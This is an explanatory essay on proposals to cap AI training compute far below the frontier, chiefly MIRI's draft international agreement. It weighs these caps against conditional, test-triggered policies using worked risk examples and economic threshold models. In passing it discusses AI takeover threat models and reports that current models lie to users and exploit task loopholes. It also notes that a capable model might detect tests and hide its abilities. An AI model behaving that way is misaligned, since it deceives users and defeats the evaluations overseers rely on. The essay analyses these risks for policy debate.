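# Unknown danger thresholds and the case for limiting AI training far below the frontier

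## The proposed limits and the terms they use

A training cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed setting the cap far below the amount used to train the largest existing models. They argue that nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to take control from humans, and that building one that capable would be an irreversible mistake. The most detailed proposal is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The main alternative is to restrict AI development only once tests show that a model is dangerous.

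### Training compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, an algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and every parameter is adjusted slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. Repeating this across trillions of words takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. These totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times 10^24 FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of a chip or group of chips.

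Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, an untrained network learns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses, such as holding a conversation or working through a long problem. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, also uses compute but doesn't change the parameters.

Definitions of training compute differ in what they include. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the scale of AI development, counts a model's final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. The MIRI draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis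 and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run more broadly, as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning and large-scale searches over training settings. The draft also sets rules for counting compute at different levels of numerical precision, so that a developer cannot reduce the total by changing the number format.

### The frontier, superintelligence and the takeover threshold

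The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a cap at a fixed number of FLOP can be just under it one year and far under it a few years later.

In their argument, Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean roughly AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. For the legal text they wanted a definition tied to the harm, so they define it as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." An AI might meet only the second definition if it could defeat humanity but was still worse than people at some tasks.

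The takeover threshold matters most to the case for a low cap. It is the capability at which an AI could permanently take control from humans if it tried. An AI could reach this threshold without wanting to take control, and the threshold may well lie below superintelligence. The MIRI draft is meant to stop development even earlier, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, because such a system might carry development the rest of the way in months or a few years.

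### Caps and conditional policies

A training cap applies before a model exists to be examined. The regulator needs to know how much compute a planned run will use, which the developer can calculate in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If the total exceeds the limit, the run does not start, even if the model would have been harmless.

A conditional policy lets development continue until a stated sign of danger, called a tripwire, appears, and then requires safeguards or a stop. For example, a company might test each new model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to stronger security if a model has it. This policy leaves harmless models unrestricted, but it works only if the test detects the danger and people can still contain the danger once a model poses it.

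Under either approach, the safety margin is the distance between the limit and the lowest level thought dangerous. A cap can have a small margin, and how low to set it is a further choice. A limit on compute could be set at the largest amount used so far or hundreds of times lower, and the proposals below differ on this by a factor of a thousand.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay that month, he called for a worldwide and indefinite moratorium on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. His proposal added to the idea of a pause a ceiling on training compute that would move downward over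 the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." If better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, a fixed limit becomes looser every year. The essay gives no figure for the ceiling.

Later in 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed numerical limits in a draft treaty for a global compute cap. It would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, with a conference of member states reviewing the upper limit at least once a year. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the limit, so the treaty as drafted would have required GPT-4 to be withdrawn from the market.

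In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed one hard limit on the total compute that goes into a neural network and another on the speed at which it runs, but left both numbers blank. The total would include compute spent on preparing the data and on any earlier networks used as ingredients, so that developers could not evade the limit by shifting compute to those steps. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 version, *How to not build AGI*, sets the limits at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation, with compulsory reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The speed limit corresponds to very roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips all running one system.

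Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model at the time, as he notes. He meant it as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence, and proposed licensing and strict legal liability for developers to address the dangers of less extreme systems. The cap is a true training limit, since it is set in advance and does not depend on test results, but it has little or no margin below the frontier. The argument for staying far below an unknown danger level therefore applies much less to Aguirre's cap than to limits like Miotti and Wasil's 10^24 FLOP.

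In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and that governments should therefore prevent it everywhere. The book's website includes an illustrative treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same FLOP limits as the MIRI report. The site describes these numbers as best guesses that need further study.

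### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI version as an agreement led by the United States and China, which other states would join. Its central rules are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
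| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Running models that already exist | Allowed, on monitored chips where the cluster is large |

For runs in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing before training began, and the code could use only techniques from an official whitelist. (The treaty on the book's website is laxer here: a run counts as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can ask for more time.) The agreement's technical body could also pause a run if monitoring found worrying capabilities or behavior, so the draft includes a conditional policy too, for runs below the cap.

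The post-training limit exists because some models already exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025. Developers have released the weights (trained parameters) of many of these models, and no government could realistically recall the copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using old models but restricts how far anyone can improve them. It treats all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. A model that took 10^27 FLOP to train could stay in service, but a later run could add at most one ten-thousandth of that.

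This permission depends heavily on when an agreement starts. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They acknowledge that a model that was dangerous just to run would call for controls on inference too, which would be more intrusive. The draft would also allow the use of any new models released before an agreement takes effect, and the August 2025 judgment does not automatically apply to them.

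The technical body may authorize particular activities that it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These may include training runs above 10^24 FLOP under its supervision. The United States and China would each hold a veto. The technical body can also change the thresholds. In an emergency, its director may change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the two governments agree to keep it.

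The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute alone would let developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the restrictions cover training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. They also cover more efficient AI chips and techniques for spreading training across many sites, which would make violations harder to detect. Some of this research would require permission, and some would be banned. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would still be allowed.

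Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability. They chose to limit compute instead because operations can be counted, while no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### Eight chips or sixteen

The MIRI draft sets a separate threshold for hardware: any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The treaty on the book's website also uses 16, which a footnote describes as twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the book, so the book's figure is eight.

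Both figures limit how much hardware someone may keep without supervision, and they work together with separate limits on the size of a model. Scher and colleagues calculate that, with fairly efficient use of the chips, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An unsupervised owner could therefore reach the range that requires approval in about a week, but could not practically train a banned model. With eight chips, the times double to about two weeks and four years. The larger allowance reduces the safety margin somewhat but makes the rule easier to enforce, since small clusters are the hardest to find.

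### How far 10^24 lies below the frontier

Scher and colleagues described their proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights. The largest models had already used far more compute. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's key figures list xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the proposed cap. OpenAI has probably exceeded that since. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, relays New York Times figures from October that put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

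| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 cap | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Scher and colleagues |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 | Parekh |

Most of these are outside estimates, because companies seldom publish their totals. When Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, the estimate is off by about a factor of two on average, based on its checks against models with known totals. That is a large error, but much smaller than a gap of several hundredfold.

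According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 500-fold gap is a little under four years of growth. Epoch puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Under the assumptions that give two years for 16 chips, a site of that size could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about eleven minutes.

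The gap in compute, however, varies across the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A reply points out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. For the models that stayed within 10^26 FLOP, the proposed cap is at most a hundred times lower than what Anthropic used. DeepSeek-V3 came near the state of the art of its day with only three times the cap. The ratio between two models' training compute is therefore not enough to tell how far apart they are in ability.

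## The argument from an unknown threshold, premise by premise

Advocates of a low cap start from ignorance about the takeover threshold. They seldom write the argument out in steps, but it amounts to five premises:

1. A takeover threshold exists, and AI development could reach it.
2. Nobody can locate it in advance.
3. Crossing it is irreversible.
4. The loss from crossing it would far exceed the cost of stopping short.
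5. A cap on training compute keeps capability below it.

Proponents usually present the argument through an analogy. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, knowing only that the edge is getting closer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP, uses the same analogy and concludes that the driver should "slam on the brakes."

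The image assumes that there is a cliff and that nobody survives the fall. It also leaves out whatever the passengers would gain by arriving. A driver who could see the edge from twenty meters away could reasonably keep going slowly. Supporters of conditional policies hope that testing will make roughly this possible for AI training.

### The support for each premise

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses human evolution to argue that a threshold exists. Human brains grew in small steps and are much like those of our nearest relatives, only three or four times larger, yet the gap in ability is huge. The same could probably happen with AI, and nobody can say how near the next such gap is without a better understanding of intelligence. This is a decent reason to expect that steady growth can bring large changes in ability. It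 is weaker evidence about takeover, because people with brains like ours had little power over the world for most of the species' history.

The claim that nobody can locate the threshold is independent of that analogy. Developers can use small training runs to forecast how well a larger model will predict text. MIRI points out that a text-prediction score means little until someone links it to real-world abilities, and that the forecasts hold only while training methods and data quality stay fixed. Both are now improving quickly.

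Unlike going over a cliff, crossing the threshold isn't necessarily irreversible, because an AI that is able to take control might not do so. Scher and colleagues address this by arguing that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They note that current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Someone who expects alignment to go well can accept that the threshold exists and still think crossing it is much less likely to lead to disaster than Scher and colleagues do.

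On the other hand, the point of no return could come before any AI has visibly taken over. *The date of AI Takeover*, a forum post, gives the example of a superhuman AI that is still confined, when nobody knows how to align it and other groups will soon build their own. Humans still run the world, but it may already be too late to change what happens next.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the starkest comparison between the harm from setting a limit too low and the harm from setting it too high. It defends the eight-chip limit on unmonitored hardware by arguing that if the limit is too low, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, whereas "Erring too high means everyone dies." The harm from a low limit may be that small for private hardware, since few people own so many chips. A cap on everyone's training runs sacrifices much more, and MIRI concedes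 that setting it too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table."

The underlying moral judgment can hold even when the loss is unlikely. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Almost anyone would refuse. But the example works because the gain is trivial, and supporters of AI development think its benefits would be much larger.

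Finally, a cap on compute holds capability down only if compute is what limits capability. MIRI calls its numbers a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors training, would not be enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

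### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them as estimates. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere in the next four tenfold increases in training compute, and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that training methods stay fixed and that crossing the threshold always ends in disaster.

The first tenfold step then carries a 25% risk. If everyone survives it, the threshold must lie in one of the three remaining steps, so the next step carries a risk of one in three. In general, if S(k) is the initial probability that the threshold lies beyond step k, the risk of taking step k after surviving the earlier ones is 1 − S(k)/S(k−1). Under this belief, each step survived makes the next one riskier, because fewer steps remain in which the threshold could lie.

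A belief with a long upper tail gives the opposite pattern. For example, S(k) = 3/(3 + k) also puts 25% on the first step but leaves a 43% chance that the threshold is more than four steps away. Each safe step is then evidence that the threshold may be very far off.

| Tenfold step | Risk if the threshold is evenly spread over four steps | Risk with a long upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 25% |
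| Second | 33% | 20% |
| Third | 50% | 17% |
| Fourth | 100% | 14% |

So a good safety record can be a reason for more or less worry, depending on what someone believed at the start. Even when risk is falling, it can still be high. Someone with the long-tailed belief who plans to take all four steps faces a 57% chance of disaster. Both columns start from the frontier, but MIRI would set the cap below it as a precaution, partly because training methods will improve before any agreement takes effect.

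If a test catches the danger in advance 90% of the time, and development stops whenever it does, the risk of disaster on the first step falls from 25% to 2.5%, because a disaster there requires both that the threshold lies in that step and that the test misses it. The next table gives the result for other detection rates, using the evenly spread belief.

| Detection rate | Risk on the first step | Total risk if development continues until the test gives a warning |
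|---|---|---|
| No test | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1% |

The last column is the rate at which the test misses. The threshold is certain to lie somewhere in the range, so developers who keep going will reach it, and the outcome depends on whether the test works when they do. At 90% detection the total risk is 10%, the same risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. A test that good would make a single step look fairly safe, but by their standard it would be nowhere near good enough to justify continuing indefinitely.

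Detection also lowers the benefit needed to justify the first step. Without a test, the step has a 75% chance of the gain and a 25% chance of the loss, so the gain must be more than a third as large as the loss. With 90% detection and no false alarms, the gain only has to be more than a thirtieth as large. This is why the dispute between low caps and conditional policies is largely about the detection rate. Two people who agree on where the threshold might be and how bad crossing it would be could still choose different policies if they disagree about how reliable the tests are.

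Supporters of conditional policies have some reason to trust them. The policies that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes tie action to specific abilities, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. These abilities might well appear long before the ability to take over the world, so tests for them could give early warning even if nobody can test for takeover directly.

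Scher and colleagues reply that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They add that waiting makes a later stop harder, because a model that is dangerous just to run would need controls on its use, more chips spread around the world, and states that come to see AI as strategically important may build secret facilities.

The example also favors conditional policies in two ways. It assumes that the test has the same detection rate for every model, though a more capable model might be better at recognizing a test and hiding what it can do. It also assumes that a warning always leads to an effective stop. If governments and companies managed that only 80% of the time, a test with a 90% detection rate would prevent 72% of disasters, and the first-step risk would be 7%. The example may err in the other direction by assuming that every crossing ends in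 disaster. If an AI above the threshold had only a one-in-five chance of taking control, every figure for the first step would be one-fifth as large.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no real foundation. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so forecasters' numbers are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

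AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. Being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. That seems right, but it supports precaution in general, not any particular cap. The 25% above is indeed arbitrary, but the effect of testing doesn't depend on it, since a 90% detection rate cuts the risk of the next step tenfold whatever the initial risk.

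### Could the threshold lie below any cap?

If nobody knows where the danger threshold is, it might be below 10^24 FLOP, or even below 10^22. The reasoning that rules out training at the frontier then seems to rule out training at every lower level too. Existing proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found limits at 10^23 FLOP, at 10^24 FLOP, at any model likely to exceed GPT-4, and at an unquantified "tolerable" level of risk. Several of the proposals would allow work above their limits only in a joint international laboratory.

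Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, gives the most extreme numbers for this objection. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He points to the human cortex, which learns everything from language to rocket science with one fairly uniform design. He guesses that someone who understood the algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on about one consumer gaming chip, using a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and organizations could then do it, and he thinks knowing where every giant data center is would help only marginally.

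In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what a human-level AI needs to run, which is close to the speed of an RTX 4090 gaming card. At that speed, thirty years of human learning, or about a billion seconds, would take roughly 10^23 operations, a tenth of the cap MIRI proposes.

Estimates of this kind vary enormously. The same post reports that Yudkowsky's figure is lower still, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude higher. One commenter objects that the comparison neglects basic differences between how graphics chips and brains run neural circuits. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* also quotes and disputes an argument from history. AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019. If so little compute could produce transformative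 AI, there is a substantial chance that someone could have built it years ago. Byrnes replies that nobody had the right algorithm, and that results from today's neural networks are little guide to how a different algorithm would behave. This reply is coherent, but it means that the evidence so far can hardly count against his view.

Experience gives defenders of a low cap a partial answer to the stopping-point problem. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none has taken over. With the methods of 2025, a cap at that level limits developers to amounts of compute that they have already used safely. Lowering the cap further would add little safety, and the drawbacks would grow. MIRI put its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, and it notes that a run on 1,000 chips is much harder to spot than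 one on 100,000. The agreement's technical body could also test new models securely to decide whether the limits need revising.

This answer holds only while the draft's research restrictions keep methods fixed. Scher and colleagues estimate that without those restrictions, the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling threefold a year, and so would the size of the clusters inspectors must find. At that rate, the 16-chip monitoring threshold would shrink to a single H100 in about two and a half years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor those.

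Kapoor and Narayanan fear this kind of escalation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they ask supporters of restrictions whether they would draw the line at openly released models, at government approval for every release, or at the movement of researchers between countries. If supporters have no answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government power to keep growing. They add that one breakthrough in cheap training could destabilize a system that relies on restricting access. The MIRI draft meets much of the first challenge by specifying what it would ban, but it does not deal well with such a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not hold up if a low-compute alternative to today's methods succeeded, although the research restrictions could expand to cover one that looked promising. Byrnes thinks that governments are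 so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results that the idea is not worth discussing.

If Byrnes is right, a compute cap does little about the danger that worries him most, and no cap, however low, can guarantee that capability stays below the threshold. A cap could still help against the danger from very large training runs.

### Is there a threshold at all?

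In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument's basic premise, that there is a critical point at which humans can no longer stay in control. They distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do on a given task, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Capability is a property of the AI, but power depends on what people connect it to, what they allow it to do and who checks its work. On this view, no amount of training compute corresponds to a loss of control, because the same model could be harmless in one society and dangerous in another.

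Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They also expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep it under supervision, with regulation where those reasons fall short. The main defenses they propose are therefore outside the model: hardening critical infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and screening purchases of dangerous biological materials. They argue that much of this would work against a misaligned AI as well as against human criminals, and that making powerful AI widely available would also help the defenders.

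One reply is that gradual change can still end in disaster. AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody should try to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away. The low-cap argument does not need a sharp threshold. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that four successive tenfold steps carry risks of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The total risk is then about 33%, even though there is no special level at which danger begins.

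The objection still changes the argument, because it implies a much lower risk from the first step, and a 2% risk is easier to justify than a 25% one. If the risk rises gradually, smaller accidents would probably come before a fatal one, and these warnings would raise the detection rate in a way that a hidden cliff would not. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, makes the related criticism that the case depends on a very fast rise in capability and would be weaker if people had a few years to work with AI near human level before it became overwhelming. The commenter would have had fewer complaints about the more modest claim that AI seems extremely dangerous.

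The point about society's defenses is better read as a claim that the threshold moves. Stronger defenses raise it, and giving AI control of more systems lowers it. Continuing to train larger models could be safe if defenses improved faster than capability, but Scher and colleagues doubt they would. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker. Even where defense eventually wins, AI may learn to attack computer networks before anyone has used it to secure them all. AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the more convincing one for weak and moderately capable systems, which can't do much that people don't permit. It is less reassuring about an AI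 that could persuade or outmaneuver the people responsible for limiting its power.

In *The term AGI is almost useless*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises anyone who predicts a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, and lists fully automated AI research as a candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI doing AI research would lead to unlimited acceleration, but concede that it could, and that some of its effects might then be discontinuous. They would watch for it with early warning systems, whereas the MIRI draft is meant to stop development before that milestone.

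## What models of hidden thresholds recommend

No AI model trained so far has taken control, so someone who accepts that the threshold is unknown could still ask why a cap should be 500 times below the frontier rather than at it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s in other settings, such as deciding how far a town can draw down a coastal aquifer before seawater ruins it. In their simplest models, a planner who has already gone further than was wise should stop there and not go back. The case for a lower cap depends on how AI may differ from those models.

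### The basic stopping rule

Suppose developers have reached some level of capability without harm and are considering one more step. The world gains G if the danger threshold lies beyond that step and loses D if it lies within it. Let h be the probability that the threshold lies within the step, given that it isn't lower. The step is worth taking when (1 − h) × G > h × D, or equivalently, h < G/(G + D). For example, if the step's benefits would be worth 1% of what a takeover would destroy, it is worth taking only when the risk is below about 1%.

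When the steps are very small, 1 − h is close to one, and the condition simplifies to continuing while the gain per unit of added capability exceeds the hazard rate times the loss. The hazard rate at level x is f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the original probability that the threshold lies at or below x, and f(x) is its density there. Dividing by 1 − F(x) accounts for the lower levels having turned out to be safe. If the hazard rate rises with capability while the gains shrink, the two sides become equal at a single level, and the best policy is to stop there.

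Developers may already have gone past the stopping level. In this model, going back would give up benefits without improving safety, because the threshold must lie above the highest level anyone has reached. The best policy is therefore to stay put at any level between the stopping level and the level at which further progress would not be worthwhile even without any danger.

Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, derived such a band for greenhouse gas concentrations, assuming that some unknown concentration triggers a damaging event. Inside the band, emissions should equal the rate at which nature removes the gases. If the concentration starts outside the band, it should move to the nearer end. If the planner ignores the danger, there is a single best concentration instead of a band, whatever the starting point.

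For AI, the rule calls for a freeze at the frontier if the frontier is inside the band and more training if it is still below, so it favors stopping only if the next step is risky enough. But it does undercut the common use of past safe steps as a reason to go further. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, point out that the planner has no reason to revise the original plan as safe steps accumulate, because the plan already allowed for that information. Someone who decided in advance to stop at a certain level should still stop there, even if every step so far has been safe.

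The band exists only when the danger is a fixed threshold at an unknown level. Tsur and Zemel contrast this with events that chance can trigger at any time, such as a disease outbreak that needs both pollution and the wrong weather. The risk of such events depends on the current level, not the highest level reached so far, so staying at the same level is not entirely safe and lowering it can reduce the danger. AI takeover could be partly like this. An AI above the threshold takes control only if it tries, so a good record may partly reflect the goals that existing models happened to acquire, and another model of the same size might acquire different ones. Even if every year at the frontier carried a 20% risk, three years would pass without disaster about half the time.

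The rule also depends on the shape of people's beliefs. The usual proofs assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises. But it does fall under the long-tailed belief in the previous section's worked example, where the chance of surviving k tenfold steps is 3/(3 + k). If each step brings the same gain, then k steps are worth taking whenever one step's gain is more than a third of the loss, whatever k is, so the gamble is either worth continuing forever or not worth starting. People who hold such a belief could reasonably reject a freeze at the frontier, but only if they value the gain from each step very highly compared with the loss.

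*Watch your step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds a hidden threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The model's policymaker observes in each period whether the climate has tipped, and so learns which temperatures are safe. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. These changes are substantial but far from an immediate halt to emissions. In the model, tipping makes the climate worse to live with, but the economy continues afterwards. If the loss were human extinction, the same kind of calculation could give a much stricter limit, depending on how likely the threshold is to be near.

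### Several parties and one threshold

Unlike a single planner, no developer or country bears the whole loss. Tsur and Zemel describe an earlier model of theirs in which a growing economy should eventually end all emissions above the natural rate, because as it grows it has more to lose and can more easily afford substitutes. The market, left to itself, instead uses as much fossil fuel as is profitable.

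*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) models several parties that share a resource with a hidden threshold. Each year they can use the amount they already know to be safe, or any of them can take more. If their total use crosses the threshold, the resource becomes worthless forever. The parties are identical and hold the same beliefs about where the threshold lies.

There is always an equilibrium in which everyone grabs as much as possible at once, because nobody gains by holding back when the others will destroy the resource anyway. For most starting points there is also a cautious equilibrium, in which the parties take at most one step and then stay there permanently. The more valuable the safe level already is, the smaller the step. Above a certain level nobody moves, and fear of collapse is enough to restrain the parties without any outside authority.

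The cautious equilibrium still usually involves too much risk, because each party keeps its own gain from a step but shares the danger with everyone. In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, and the parties value each year at 80% of the one before. If the middle of the range has proved safe, his formulas imply that a single owner would stay there, five parties would together take a step with an 8% chance of collapse, and ten would together take one with a 50% chance. Diekert chose this unrealistically heavy discounting to make the effect visible. If the parties valued each year at 95% of the one before, even ten would stay at the middle.

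A freeze at the frontier might therefore be easier to sustain than it looks, if the parties are patient and agree about the danger. AI developers disagree about the danger, and the model does not cover that case.

Diekert's one-step result is also relevant to the idea that developers can make training safer by increasing its scale gradually. The probability that the threshold lies between two levels is the same whether developers cover the distance in one step or ten. Small steps reduce the danger only if developers get some warning before crossing the threshold, or if going slightly over it does less harm than going far over it. Diekert finds, in a model without warnings, that a gradual approach can become the best policy when the harm grows steeply with the overshoot. The harm from AI may well grow this way, since people would probably find a model just above the threshold easier to contain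 than one far above it.

### Harm that arrives late

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), catastrophe follows the crossing of a threshold after a random delay, rather than immediately as in the models discussed so far. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice breaks and the skater can still turn back towards the shore in the meantime. The planner in their model cannot see this crack, which is the crossing, and observes only the catastrophe.

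A safe record is then weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the last tenfold increase in training compute had a 25% chance of crossing the threshold, and that harm follows a crossing after an average delay of one or five years. In Liski and Salanié's model, the chance of harm in the next month, given a crossing, is the same however long the wait has been. As time passes without harm, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed falls as follows:

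| Time since the step, without harm | Average delay of one year | Average delay of five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| One year | 11% | 21% |
| Two years | 4% | 18% |
| Five years | 0.2% | 11% |

At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers take a tenfold step about every 17 months. If the delay averages five years, the probability would have fallen only from 25% to 20% by the time they completed the next step.

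There are plausible reasons to expect a delay with AI. A model that could take control might need to wait until people had given it access to enough computers, money or machinery. The decisive event might also be the theft or open release of a model that someone later makes dangerous. But nobody has measured such a delay, and a defender of frontier training could reply that a capable AI would have reasons to act quickly, before a rival replaced it.

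Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy" for the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe. At the point where the planner stops after a steady rise, the gain from going slightly further equals k × [(1 − L) × h × D + L × D′]. Here L is the legacy, h is the hazard rate, D is the damage, and D′ is the rate at which damage rises with the level in place when the catastrophe occurs. The factor k discounts harm because it arrives later. With an average delay of five years and a discount rate of 3%, k is 0.87, so the delay alone justifies only a little extra risk. If L is zero, the formula is the basic rule with harm multiplied by k. If L is one, the planner can no longer prevent the catastrophe, only limit the damage.

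Liski and Salanié find that a higher legacy can call for either more caution or less. When retreating would do little to reduce the damage, the planner becomes fatalistic and takes more risk to enjoy the benefits while they last. In one of their examples, about a limit on total carbon emissions, a high enough legacy makes it best to emit at the maximum rate forever, which makes the catastrophe certain. When retreating would reduce the damage a lot, the planner retreats, waits, and then returns to the old level as confidence grows, but does not go beyond it. In a simulated epidemic of this kind, the best policy is a complete lockdown followed by a gradual return to the original number of infections.

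Tankov (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of a climate tipping point that people can detect only through noisy measurements. The best policy alternates between strong and weak emission cuts as the perceived danger changes.

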